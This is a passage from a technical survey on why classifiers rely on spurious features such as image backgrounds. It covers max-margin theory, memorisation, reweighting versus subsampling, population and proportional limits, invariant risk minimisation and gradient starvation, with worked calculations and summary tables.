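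A contribution of 0.8 is enough to cause errors, because reversing the spurious feature lowers the margin of a majority example by 1.6. An example with a margin of 1 falls to −0.6 and is misclassified. Examples with margins above 1.6 are still classified correctly. Puli and colleagues therefore object that a positive spurious weight does not by itself explain bad test results, and they give an example in which the weight is positive and test accuracy is 100%.

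Nagarajan and colleagues did find large errors on a small medical dataset, where a classifier uses 20 features to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. They selected training data in which use of public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The max-margin classifier labelled 99.5% of test cases correctly when transport agreed with the label, but only 57.2% when it disagreed. The weight on transport was just 12% of the length of the weight vector, compared with 0.8% for a classifier trained on the original data. The norm needed to separate the data using the other features grew with the number of examples, as the theory requires.

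### Whether more data removes the skew

Collecting more photographs of the same kind enlarges the minority and the majority together, so the effect on κ depends on how the norms grow. Suppose the norm needed for n examples grows as n^α. The minority has (1 − p)n examples, so

κ = ((1 − p)n)^α / n^α = (1 − p)^α.

The sample size cancels out of κ, so with p = 0.9 and α = 0.5, κ is 0.32 for any number of examples, and the sharper lower bound tends to 0.37. With α = 0.25, κ is 0.56, and the lower bound falls below zero, so it no longer guarantees any reliance on the spurious feature. At p = 0.99, however, even α = 0.25 gives κ = 0.32. These values are calculated from an assumed growth law. Nagarajan and colleagues take the growth as given and do not fit a law to it or explain it, although they suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder examples.

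The result depends on how fast the norm grows with n. If it grew only with the logarithm of n, κ at p = 0.9 would be 0.75 for 10,000 examples and 0.83 for a million, so more data would help, but slowly. If the norm stopped growing, κ would tend to 1 and the upper bound on the spurious weight would tend to zero. This happens in a toy model in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), where the core feature separates the classes with a true margin of 0.1. As the sample grows, the minority group's margin approaches that value. More data can therefore remove a geometric skew once the minority contains examples as hard as any in the majority.

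### Memorising the minority

The norms may be growing because classifiers memorise hard examples through accidental details that do not recur in new data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, which examines *overparameterised* models, those with more adjustable weights than they need to fit the training data perfectly. They gave minority groups extra weight in the loss and varied model size. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

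In their theory, each example has a core feature, a spurious feature and many pure-noise inputs. With enough noise inputs, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. A classifier can then correct one training example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights, with almost no effect on other examples. Each correction adds about the same amount to the squared length of the weight vector, so the max-margin classifier tends to memorise as few examples as possible.

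In the setting studied by Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature is noisy. If its standard deviation is 1, about 16% of examples have a core value on the wrong side of zero, and a classifier that ignores the spurious feature must memorise at least those. A classifier that uses the nearly noiseless spurious feature must memorise only the minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the squared norm of the weights is at least proportional to the number of training examples, n, when the classifier ignores the spurious feature, and at most a constant plus a multiple of the minority size when it ignores the core feature. If the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and the model is large enough, the max-margin classifier's worst-group error is at least two thirds. In a comparable case without the noise inputs, a reweighted classifier's worst-group error is below one quarter.

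These bounds suggest a source for the growth law with α = 0.5, because a squared norm proportional to n means a norm proportional to √n. However, they rely on a noisy core feature, which Nagarajan and colleagues do not assume, and this noise is itself a reason to use the spurious feature. Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues show that overparameterisation is harmful only in some circumstances. When they balanced the groups or replaced the spurious signal with noise, larger models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

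Puli and colleagues proved that memorisation can favour the spurious feature even when the core feature equals the label. Their theorem covers the artificial data described earlier, with a spurious input B times as large as the core input and many inputs of pure noise. Let n be the number of examples, k the number in the minority and d the number of inputs. The spurious contribution exceeds the core contribution, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if

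- n is large enough and k is less than n/10,
- d is at least C₁·k·ln(3n), and
- B is greater than C₂·√(d/k),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The large B makes the spurious feature a cheap way to classify the majority. The noise inputs make it cheap to repair the minority. To see why, add up the noise vectors of the minority examples, each multiplied by its label, and use the sum as weights. Every minority example gains a margin that grows in proportion to d, because its own noise vector is part of the sum. The effect on majority examples is a sum of random terms that mostly cancel, so it grows only as √d.

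A reliance above 1 means the classifier labels at most half of new minority examples correctly. In the paper's experiment, accuracy was about 90% on new majority examples and about 30% on new minority examples. The model had fewer inputs than training examples, so overparameterisation is not necessary for this failure. The theorem may not cover this experiment, because with 300 inputs and about 100 minority examples, the condition on d holds only if C₁ is below about 0.37, and the paper does not give the value of C₁. If d and p stay fixed as n grows, k also grows until d is too small to meet the condition, and the theorem no longer guarantees failure.

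This argument depends on the spurious input being large. Holstege and colleagues show more generally that a contribution of a given size adds less to the squared norm when it comes from a direction in which the data vary widely. Whitening removes this advantage by equalising the variances.

Puli and colleagues propose changing the goal of training instead. The max-margin classifier allows some margins to be far larger than others, as long as the smallest is large enough. On their artificial data with fewer input dimensions than examples, the only linear classifier that gives every example the same positive margin uses the core feature alone, so they designed four losses that discourage large margins as well as small ones. Without group labels for tuning, these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 69% to 75–79% on Waterbirds and from 58% to 70–77% on CelebA. The networks in these tests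 had far more weights than examples, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply, but the gains are consistent with unequal margins contributing to reliance on the spurious feature.

### Extreme examples and the shape of the distribution

A geometric skew can arise without memorisation through noise inputs, as in the half-hidden cow example, which has just two features. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) studied how the tails of the distribution produce such a skew. They point out that Nagarajan and colleagues derive a lower bound on the spurious weight without saying which distributions make that bound positive.

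In their model, each combination of label and background forms a cloud of points. The clouds have the same round shape and differ only in their centres. The max-margin classifier depends on the points furthest out towards the other class. In a cloud with Gaussian tails and standard deviation 1, the most extreme of n points lies about √(2 ln n) from the centre, so a large majority cloud reaches further than a small minority one. A uniform cloud has a hard edge, which both groups soon reach.

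Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that these cases can have opposite outcomes. Let ψ be the distance that the background shifts each centre. If the majority reaches further than the minority by more than 2ψ, the max-margin classifier converges to the one that training without minority examples would produce. If the difference in reach becomes negligible compared with ψ, as it does for uniform clouds, the classifier converges to one that uses only the core feature.

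The size of the Gaussian effect can be calculated from Chaudhuri and colleagues' formulas. With 900 majority and 100 minority points, the clouds reach about 3.69 and 3.03, a difference of 0.65, so the theorem requires ψ to be below about 0.33. With a thousand times as many points in each group, the difference shrinks to 0.44. More data at a fixed p therefore weakens the effect, but very slowly. In their worked example, the minority becomes an ever smaller share of the data, and the class centres move apart so that the classes stay separable. Even then, their condition implies that the spurious contribution at a majority cloud's centre is less than a sixth of the core contribution. These results suggest that Gaussian tails in two dimensions can tilt a classifier permanently, but that the tilt is modest in this example.

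The four explanations share the same preference for short weight vectors but differ in what makes the core feature expensive:

| Account | Core feature | Why separating all the data by it is costly | Pure-noise inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Predicts the label perfectly, but varies between examples | The norm grows with sample size, which they observe but do not derive | Not required |
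| Sagawa and colleagues | Noisy | Many examples lie on the wrong side and need memorising | Required, in large numbers |
| Puli and colleagues | Equals the label | The core input is much smaller than the spurious one | Required, but can be fewer than the examples |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Separates the sample, with random variation | The larger group contains more extreme examples | Not required |

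### Why reweighting fades and subsampling does not

One way to handle a small minority group is to *reweight* the loss, for example by counting each minority example nine times when p = 0.9. On the four points, this works as well as balanced data because it removes the statistical skew. But it cannot remove a geometric skew, because the max-margin classifier depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

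Under the exponential loss, reweighting matters less as training continues. Multiplying an example's loss by q has the same effect as lowering its margin m by ln q, because q·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln q)). For q = 9 the shift is about 2.2. On separable data the smallest margins grow roughly as ln t, so the shift equals 32% of the margin at t = 1,000 and 16% at t = 1,000,000. By this estimate, the effect of reweighting fades as 1/ln t, the same slow rate at which reliance on the spurious feature falls in the four-point example. In the half-hidden example, any positive weights eventually lead to the same direction, with a = 1.6 and b = 0.6.

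Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this fading in neural networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, weighting the classes in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images labelled "dog". For a given test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, similar to the 78% agreement between models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded for a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes, and developers usually stop after three or four.

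When Byrd and Lipton removed training images from one class, the networks developed a lasting bias towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Their experiments concern imbalanced classes, not spurious features, but the same reasoning applies to groups. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account based on margins. According to the summary in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), weights leave the final classifier unchanged but can speed up convergence.

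*Subsampling* discards majority examples at random until the groups are equally large, which changes the points the max-margin classifier has to separate. In the half-hidden example, if we keep 100 of the 900 majority photographs, each group has the same chance, about 0.4, of including a half-hidden animal. A tilt can still occur, but is equally likely in either direction. In the memorisation account, subsampling reduces the number of examples a core-based classifier has to memorise without changing the size of the minority.

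Subsampling has produced large gains in worst-group performance. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a subsample containing 3.4% of CelebA's training data, its worst-group error was 15.1%. The best reweighted model, a small network trained on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and almost the same average error. Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained the last layer on a balanced subsample, which raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The improvement was nearly the same when they first reduced the representation from 2,048 numbers to four. This is evidence against the idea that subsampling helps only by preventing memorisation through thousands of noise inputs, although a fine-tuned network may already have memorised examples in its representation. Puli and colleagues note that a model can overfit the smaller dataset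 more easily.

Reweighting can still be useful if training does not approach the limit. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) argues that theories of the limit leave out the long earlier phase of training in which the loss weights help. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, stops those weights from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the influence of the loss weights, but that influence then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalise large weights, did not restore it. If the data are not separable, the optimal network weights are finite and reweighting can change the final classifier. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found both patterns on artificial data.

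A more durable alternative, proposed by Nagarajan and colleagues, is to require larger margins on minority examples by multiplying their margins by a small constant c before maximising the smallest margin. In the half-hidden example with c = 0.25, the minority condition becomes a − b ≥ 4 and the solution is a = 4 and b = 0, so the classifier ignores the ground. The method requires group labels and a well-chosen constant. With c = 0.125, the solution is a = 7.2 and b = −0.8, so the classifier relies on the ground in the opposite direction.

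Recent work on classes of unequal size clarifies when such adjustments help, though the results carry over to spurious features only by analogy. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that adding a fixed offset to the classifier's output becomes useless as its weights grow, for the same reason that reweighting does. The paper's approximation implies that discarding data never helps when the margin adjustment is well tuned. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that, under severe imbalance, the effect of rebalancing the margins depends on the strength of the signal. When the signal is strong, the max-margin classifier does well without adjustment. When the signal is moderate, the classifier misclassifies almost every minority example unless the margins are rebalanced. When the signal is weak, rebalancing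 cannot bring the average error of the two classes below one half.

### What max-margin theory cannot determine

These theorems describe the end point of training and do not account for training time. A classifier stopped after a realistic number of steps relies on the spurious feature because of both the statistical and the geometric skew, and a formula for the limit cannot separate their effects. Nagarajan and colleagues show that in their linear tasks, lasting reliance requires at least one of these skews, but they do not claim this for deep networks.

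The proofs also need conditions that real datasets may not meet. The memorisation theorem of Sagawa and colleagues requires at least 100 minority examples, and these can make up at most one part in 2,001 of the data, so the dataset must have more than 200,000 examples. Waterbirds is far smaller and has a much larger minority share. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism can occur, but the evidence that it occurs on Waterbirds comes from experiments.

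Deep networks learn their features during training, so there is no fixed set of core inputs in which to measure w_min and w_all. Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far a network's weights moved from their starting values before it fitted the data. On CIFAR-10, this distance grew with the number of examples under plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, but levelled off under Adam with a shrinking step size. They attribute the levelling off to the shrinking steps, so the distance may not reflect the geometry of the data.

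## Theory with unlimited data: which idealisations remove the reliance and which do not

More data and more training time address different causes of reliance, so neither can replace the other. With unlimited data from the training distribution (the *population limit*), a geometric skew usually disappears, but reliance still declines slowly, logarithmically with training time. If the core feature is noisy, reliance can persist even with both unlimited data and unlimited training time.

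### A perfect core feature

With unlimited data and training time, only the *support* of the data matters, which is the set of examples that can occur at all, however rarely. Suppose, as Nagarajan and colleagues do, that the ground is independent of the animal's shape within each class. Then every cow shape that occurs on grass also occurs on sand, and the argument for the four points applies to each shape. A spurious weight that raises the margin on one ground lowers it by the same amount on the other, so the max-margin classifier ignores the ground for any p below 1.

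A larger sample comes closer to this limit because its minority group is more likely to include a half-hidden animal. The max-margin classifier relied on the ground only when that group contained none. At p = 0.9, the probability that it contains none falls from about 0.6 with 1,000 photographs to 0.007 with 10,000 and 10^−22 with 100,000.

Unlimited data does not remove the reliance that remains after finite training time. The formulas for the four-point task contain p and t but no sample size, so a larger sample only estimates p more precisely. With 1,000 photographs, the observed share of majority examples typically lies within 0.01 of 0.9, which puts the ceiling on the spurious weight between about 1.05 and 1.15. With a million photographs, the ceiling is 1.10 to two decimal places, and the ratio of spurious to core weight at t = 1,000 is still 0.17. The population meets even the strictest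 condition behind the 1/ln t bounds, that core features have the same distribution in both groups.

If a learner sees each photograph once and takes one step per photograph, training time t grows in proportion to the number of photographs. With a step size of 0.1, ten billion photographs give t = 10^9, and for p = 0.9 the ratio is then 0.054.

### Core features with no gap between the classes

The half-hidden animals still had a core value of 0.25. Many datasets have no such minimum, and larger samples keep adding harder examples. Suppose the core value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for cows and between −1 and 0 for camels, while the ground contributes +1 or −1 as before. Shape still determines the label perfectly, but no finite weight gives every possible animal a margin of 1. The population therefore has no max-margin classifier, and the order of the limits could matter.

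With unlimited training time, the classifier approaches the max-margin solution. In a sample of n photographs with p = 0.9, the hardest majority animal has a core value of about 1/(0.9n) and the hardest minority animal about 1/(0.1n), so the max-margin classifier has a core weight of about 0.18n and a spurious weight of about 0.8. The norm ratio κ, which measures the geometric skew, is about 0.11 at every sample size. But for a clearly visible animal, the ratio of spurious to core contribution is only 4.4/n, or 0.0044 for 1,000 photographs. When κ is constant, the spurious contribution stays large compared with the smallest margin, but typical margins can grow far beyond the smallest one.

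If the limit of unlimited data is taken first, the spurious weight under the exponential loss again approaches 1.10, while the core weight grows roughly as (1.8t)^(1/3). The ratio for a clearly visible animal is 0.09 at t = 1,000 and 0.009 at t = 1,000,000, compared with 0.17 and 0.083 in the four-point task. Reliance falls as a power of t rather than as 1/ln t because animals close to the boundary keep the gradient from dying out. It tends to zero whichever limit is taken first. These figures are calculated from the training equations, not taken from a published result.

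The fixed number of inputs is essential here. If a linear classifier with a fixed number of inputs labels n random examples correctly, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution shrinks roughly as 1/n. A lasting tilt towards the ground would mislabel a fixed share of the minority, so enough data rules it out. Typical reliance can stay high only if the problem itself changes as the data grow, for instance by gaining inputs. Binary-MNIST has 50,000 core inputs and at most 6,400 images, so in this sense it is very far from the population limit.

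### Perfect core features that still leave reliance

The argument from the support fails if shape and ground depend on each other within a class. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, every cow's core and spurious values add up to 1, and every camel's add up to −1. Suppose the cows' core values run from 0.25 to 1.5, so their spurious values run from 0.75 down to −0.5. The core value alone determines the label, but a classifier that uses only the core value needs a weight of 4 to give every cow a margin of at least 1. Equal weights of 1 give every animal a margin of exactly 1 with a weight vector of length 1.41, and this is the max-margin classifier. More data cannot change it, because the combinations of core and spurious values that would penalise the spurious weight never occur in training.

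Reliance can also persist in practice when there are many spurious features. Suppose 20 independent background details each agree with the label in 90% of photographs. Only about one photograph in 140,000 has at least half of the details disagreeing with the label, so in a sample of 1,000 a majority vote of the details almost certainly separates the classes. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that with D such features, and D large enough for the sample, the combined spurious weight exceeds the core weight by a factor that grows at least as fast as √D. In the population limit, every combination occurs and the max-margin classifier ignores all 20 details. But the combination in which all 20 disagree with the label has probability 10^−20, so no real dataset will contain it.

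### A noisy core feature

But the reliance remains in the population limit when the core feature leaves some doubt about the label that the spurious feature can reduce. Suppose the two classes are equally common. Given an animal's label y, let the core value x_c and the spurious value x_s be independent and normally distributed, both with mean y, and with standard deviations σ_c and σ_s respectively.

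The classifier with the fewest errors on this distribution compares the probabilities of the two labels. A feature with value x contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its two densities:

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2σ²) = 2x/σ².

Adding the contributions of both features gives the log-odds of "cow" against "camel":

2x_c/σ_c² + 2x_s/σ_s².

Each weight is therefore inversely proportional to the variance. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the same rule for features with mean μ, giving an optimal coefficient of 2μ/σ². Nagarajan and colleagues mistakenly divide by the standard deviation in their appendix, but this does not affect their point that reliance vanishes as the core noise goes to zero.

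With σ_c = 1 and σ_s = 2, the correct weights are in the proportion 1 to 0.25, and not 1 to 0.5. The error rates confirm this:

| Classifier | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy with the spurious feature reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Weights 1 and 0.25 | 86.8% | 74.9% |
| Weights 1 and 0.5 | 85.6% | 63.8% |

Ordinary training uses the spurious feature here because it raises accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on data like the training data. If the correlation reverses, using it lowers accuracy by 9.2 points. Because the classes overlap, the logistic loss has its minimum at finite weights, 2 for the core feature and 0.5 for the spurious one, and gradient descent converges to them. More data brings the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight closer to 0.25, so it does not remove the reliance.

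A two-valued spurious feature links this case to the theory of training time. If the ground is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability p, it contributes ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds. The exponential loss is lowest when the classifier's output is half the log-odds, which gives a core weight of 1/σ_c² and a spurious weight of ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). This spurious weight equals the ceiling in the four-point task. With a perfect core feature, the core weight grows without bound, so the spurious weight matters less and less. If the core feature is even slightly noisy, the core weight stops at 1/σ_c² and some reliance remains, though it can be very small. For p = 0.9, the ratio of spurious to core weight stays at 1.10 when σ_c = 1, at 0.27 when σ_c = 0.5 and at 0.011 when σ_c = 0.1.

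### Noise that does no harm

Label noise does not always lead to reliance on spurious features. Suppose people label each photograph by looking only at the animal, with occasional random mistakes, and the photographers collected mostly cows on grass. Once the animal's shape is known, the ground adds no information about the label, so the best classifier ignores it.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) build their analysis on this distinction in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. Under what they call *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes between settings but the relation between the whole input and the label stays the same. ERM then finds the ideal predictor with enough data, provided that the model class contains it. If the label influences the spurious feature, or a hidden common cause influences both, ERM keeps using the spurious feature even with infinite data.

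They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, with training sets of 1,000 to 60,000 images. In some versions, the correlation came from how the images were selected or from the label itself. Colour then agreed with the label in about 90% of images in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. In the version with a hidden common cause, colour instead indicated, at the same three rates, whether a random error had changed the label. ERM did about as well as a method designed to ignore colour when selection produced the correlation, but did badly at every sample size in the other versions.

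More data did not help in the version where colour follows the label, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. Ahuja and colleagues first flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape agreed with the final label 75% of the time. Colour agreed with it 85% of the time on average. Shape therefore contributes ln 3 = 1.10 to the log-odds, and colour contributes 1.73. When the two disagree, the best classifier on the pooled data follows colour, which is wrong for 90% of the test images.

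### Sample size and dimension growing together

In classical statistics, the number of examples grows while the number of inputs stays fixed. Modern models often have at least as many inputs as examples, so theorists also study a *proportional limit*, in which both grow in proportion. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) solves this case for *ridge regression*, which minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector.

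In the paper's data model, each input has a core half and a spurious half, with d numbers in each. The target is a linear function of the core half plus independent noise, so the spurious half adds no information about the target once the core half is known. To measure reliance, the paper combines the background of one image with the foreground of an unrelated image. The learned spurious correlation, C, is the covariance between the trained model's output on this composite and the label of the image the background came from. If the model ignores backgrounds, C is zero.

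Without a penalty, and with enough examples for a unique solution, C averages to zero over the label noise. With a positive penalty, C is close to

θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ

when n and d are large. Here θ is the vector of true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, and P keeps only the spurious half of a vector. The number τ is an effective penalty, the positive solution of

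1 − λ/τ = (1/n)·tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

A simple special case makes the formula easier to read. Let every input have variance 1, and let each core input have a correlation of α with one spurious partner and zero with everything else. If θ has length 1, the formula becomes

C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²),

and the average spurious weight divided by the average core weight is

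ατ / (1 − α² + τ).

For α = 0.8, an effective penalty of τ = 0.1 gives C = 0.11 and a weight ratio of 0.17. At τ = 0.6, C reaches its maximum of 0.20 and the ratio is 0.50. At τ = 10, C falls to 0.05 while the ratio rises to 0.77. A heavy penalty shrinks the whole output, so C goes to zero even though the background's share of that output keeps growing. A small C under a heavy penalty is therefore not evidence that a model prefers core features.

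The penalty causes reliance because it discourages large core weights, and the correlated background can recover some of the lost signal. The term 1 − α² is the part of the background's variance that the core feature does not explain. In the general formula, a matrix called the Schur complement replaces this term. The smaller it is, the more easily the background can substitute for the core feature. Reliance also increases when the background's variation is concentrated in a few directions, which is how Bombari and Mondelli define a simple feature. When they spread out the background's variation in photographs of boats and trucks, C fell.

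If the number of inputs is fixed and n goes to infinity, the right-hand side of the equation for τ goes to zero, so τ approaches λ. A fixed penalty therefore leaves some reliance on the background even with unlimited data, although the background adds no information. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when the core inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and n is sufficiently larger than d, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where C is positive and increases with the penalty. Choosing the penalty by its accuracy on ordinary validation data will therefore leave some reliance in this setting.

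Overparameterisation can have the same effect without any explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli study a network with a fixed random first layer and far more units than training examples. They prove that its predictions match those of ridge regression with an effective λ that stays positive even if the network's own penalty is zero. This effective λ is proportional to d/n and to a measure of how non-linear the units are. In their simulation with d = 400 and n = 2,000, it was about 0.05 for a common non-linear unit, with C clearly positive, and about 0.005 for a nearly linear unit, with C close to zero. The formula suggests that increasing n relative to d would remove this source of reliance, but the theorem covers only n and d of the same order.

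### Reliance that comes and goes during training

Ridge theory describes the end point of training. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, instead derive the whole path of a linear classifier in high dimension. The classifier minimises squared error with stochastic gradient descent and sees a fresh example at every step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. The data form two clouds on opposite sides of the origin, and the direction between the clouds is the spurious feature. When both clouds follow the same labelling rule, the classifier learns at two speeds:

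time to learn the spurious direction = 1/(η(v + Δ))

time to learn the labelling rule = 1/(ηΔ).

Here η sets the step size, v is the squared distance of each cloud's centre from the origin, Δ is the variance within a cloud, and one unit of time is as many examples as there are inputs. In the paper's main example, η = 0.5, v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, so the times are 0.12 and 20. With 1,000 inputs, the classifier turns towards the spurious direction within a few hundred examples and needs tens of thousands to turn away again. The spurious direction alone classifies 90% of examples correctly, so the early classifier looks successful.

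The later correction is exponential in time, far faster than 1/ln t. Under squared error, the gradient does not fade merely because the classifier labels an example correctly by a wide margin. The classifier ends up almost perfectly aligned with the true rule, so a short training run on these data can show heavy reliance that a longer run would remove. Under logistic loss on separable data, the longer run would bring only a small improvement.

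If the two clouds follow slightly different labelling rules, no linear classifier fits both, and some preference for one group always remains. Jain and colleagues show that the favoured group can change twice during training. The classifier first favours the larger group with the less varied inputs, then the group with the more varied inputs. In the end, if the training steps are small, it favours the group with the larger product of population share and standard deviation. In one example, a group with 75% of the data and variance 0.1 has a product of 0.24, against 0.18 for a group with 25% and variance 0.5. The classifier therefore ends up favouring the first group, although it favours the second in the middle of training. Jain and colleagues also saw such reversals in small networks trained on digits and photographs, so a measurement of bias at a single moment in training may indicate the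 wrong group.

### Unlimited data from a few environments

When a spurious feature adds information about the label, more data of the same kind cannot remove a classifier's reliance on it. Data from several *environments* might, if the spurious correlation differs between them. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which considers only representations on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, and picks the one with the lowest average loss. In the coloured digits where colour follows the label, the best weight for colour is 2.20 in the environment with 90% agreement and 1.39 in the one with 80%. The best weight for shape is 1.10 in both, so only shape meets IRM's condition.

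When there are several spurious features, a combination of them can also satisfy IRM's invariance condition. Suppose two spurious features have variance 1 and, for cows, means of 1 and 2 in the first environment and 3 and 1 in the second. For camels the signs are reversed. The first feature plus twice the second has a mean of 5 for cows and a variance of 5 in both environments. Its optimal weight is therefore 2 in each, which satisfies the condition. In a new environment where both features have a mean of −1 for cows, the combination usually predicts the wrong label.

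Each environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, and each spurious feature adds one unknown. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied the case where the input is a linear mixture of normally distributed features and each environment supplies infinite data. They proved that if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, IRM recovers the ideal predictor, barring degenerate cases. Otherwise, a predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM condition with strictly lower loss than the ideal one, so it scores better on the IRM objective. With 100 independent background properties, IRM would need 101 environments. Nagarajan and colleagues note that practical benchmarks have at most three or four training domains.

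Arjovsky and colleagues had given a more demanding condition, that the number of environments grow with the number of parameters in the representation. In their experiments, though, two environments were often enough. Those experiments used problems where few non-invariant representations could appear invariant across the training environments.

The guarantee is even weaker for non-linear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal one near the training data and like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training example in 10^13 and still match ERM on almost all inputs from a sufficiently different environment. Its IRM penalty is tiny, and no realistic sample could reveal how it differs from the ideal predictor. The construction proves that the IRM objective does not rule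 out such predictors, but not that training would find one.

In practice, each environment also has a finite number of examples. Ahuja and colleagues compared how many examples ERM and IRM need, mainly for regression. Under covariate shift, both reach the ideal predictor with similar amounts of data. When the label or a hidden cause drives the spurious feature, only IRM gets close, provided the environments differ enough. To guarantee a squared distance of at most ε from the ideal weights, IRM needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance takes sixteen times as much data. If the label depends on a polynomial of degree k in the core features, the required number of environments grows as the k-th power of the number of inputs. In the digit experiment with a hidden common cause, test error was 0.45 for IRM and 0.7 for ERM, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

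Recent work treats the number of environments and the amount of data from each as separate resources. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) characterises how many environments a learner must sample at random to do well on a new random one. IRM has the harder goal of withstanding any new environment. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) presents a method to infer which features predict the label in the same way everywhere. The method's convergence rate depends on both the amount of data and how much the environments differ, so more data from near-identical environments has limited value. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) finds that, for linear models, some data from the target environment can reduce the dependence on strict causal assumptions.

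Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that the number of examples needed per domain falls in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a fixed minimum. The proof does not support this when domains disagree. It bounds how much worse a single classifier does than the best classifier for each domain, and the bound goes to zero as data accumulate. Two domains that give the same inputs opposite labels are a counterexample, because any single classifier is wrong on half of the pooled data. Zheng's bound for new domains also includes the distance between the training and test distributions, which no amount of training data can reduce.

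The following table gives the outcome for each limit. "Independent" means that the core and spurious features are independent within each class.

| Limit | Assumption | Does reliance vanish? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data and time | Perfect, independent core feature; p below 1 | Yes | As 1/ln t if there is a gap between the classes; as t^(−1/3) in the example without one |
| Unlimited data, fixed time | Same | No | More data has no effect |
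| Unlimited time, fixed data | Minority lacks the hardest examples | No | More time has no effect |
| Unlimited data and time | Noisy core feature; spurious feature adds information | No | Settles at a fixed ratio, 0.25 in the example |
| Data and inputs grow together | Ridge regression; spurious feature adds no information | On average without a penalty; not with a fixed one | Depends on the effective penalty |
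| One pass over unlimited data | Squared error; both groups share a labelling rule | Almost | Exponentially, after an early rise |
| Unlimited data per environment | IRM with a linear representation | Only with more environments than spurious dimensions | In Ahuja and colleagues' finite-sample bound, distance falls as n^(−1/4) |

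## Theory of networks that learn their own features

A linear classifier has the core feature available from the start, and training decides only how much weight to give it. A network trained in full also has to build its features, so a spurious feature can slow the learning of the core feature as well as outweigh it. If the network learns the spurious feature first, most of the loss disappears, and so does most of the gradient that would have built the core feature. Theory shows that this delays the core feature, and that the delay grows as the minority group shrinks. Simulations suggest that a network with unlimited fresh data eventually learns the core feature, but nobody has proved this for a full network.

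### Gradient starvation

Before the proofs appeared, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Logistic loss scales each example's gradient by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Once a network uses grass to label cows confidently, photographs of cows on grass contribute little to learning other features, even though they also show the shape of a cow.

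*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines feature A as starving feature B if strengthening A in the data lowers the trained network's response to B. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across the training examples and the loss includes a penalty on large weights. In the paper's example, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two classes. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training and standard regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

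The proof relies on an approximation called the *neural tangent kernel*, which treats a very wide network as linear in its weights. Features stay fixed under this approximation, so the theorem describes how much weight the network gives them, not whether it learns them.

### A core feature that the network has to build

LaBonte and Muthukumar avoid this approximation. In their task, each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). The third number agrees with the label with probability p, and the rest are noise. A linear classifier on the raw inputs can predict the label only from the third number.

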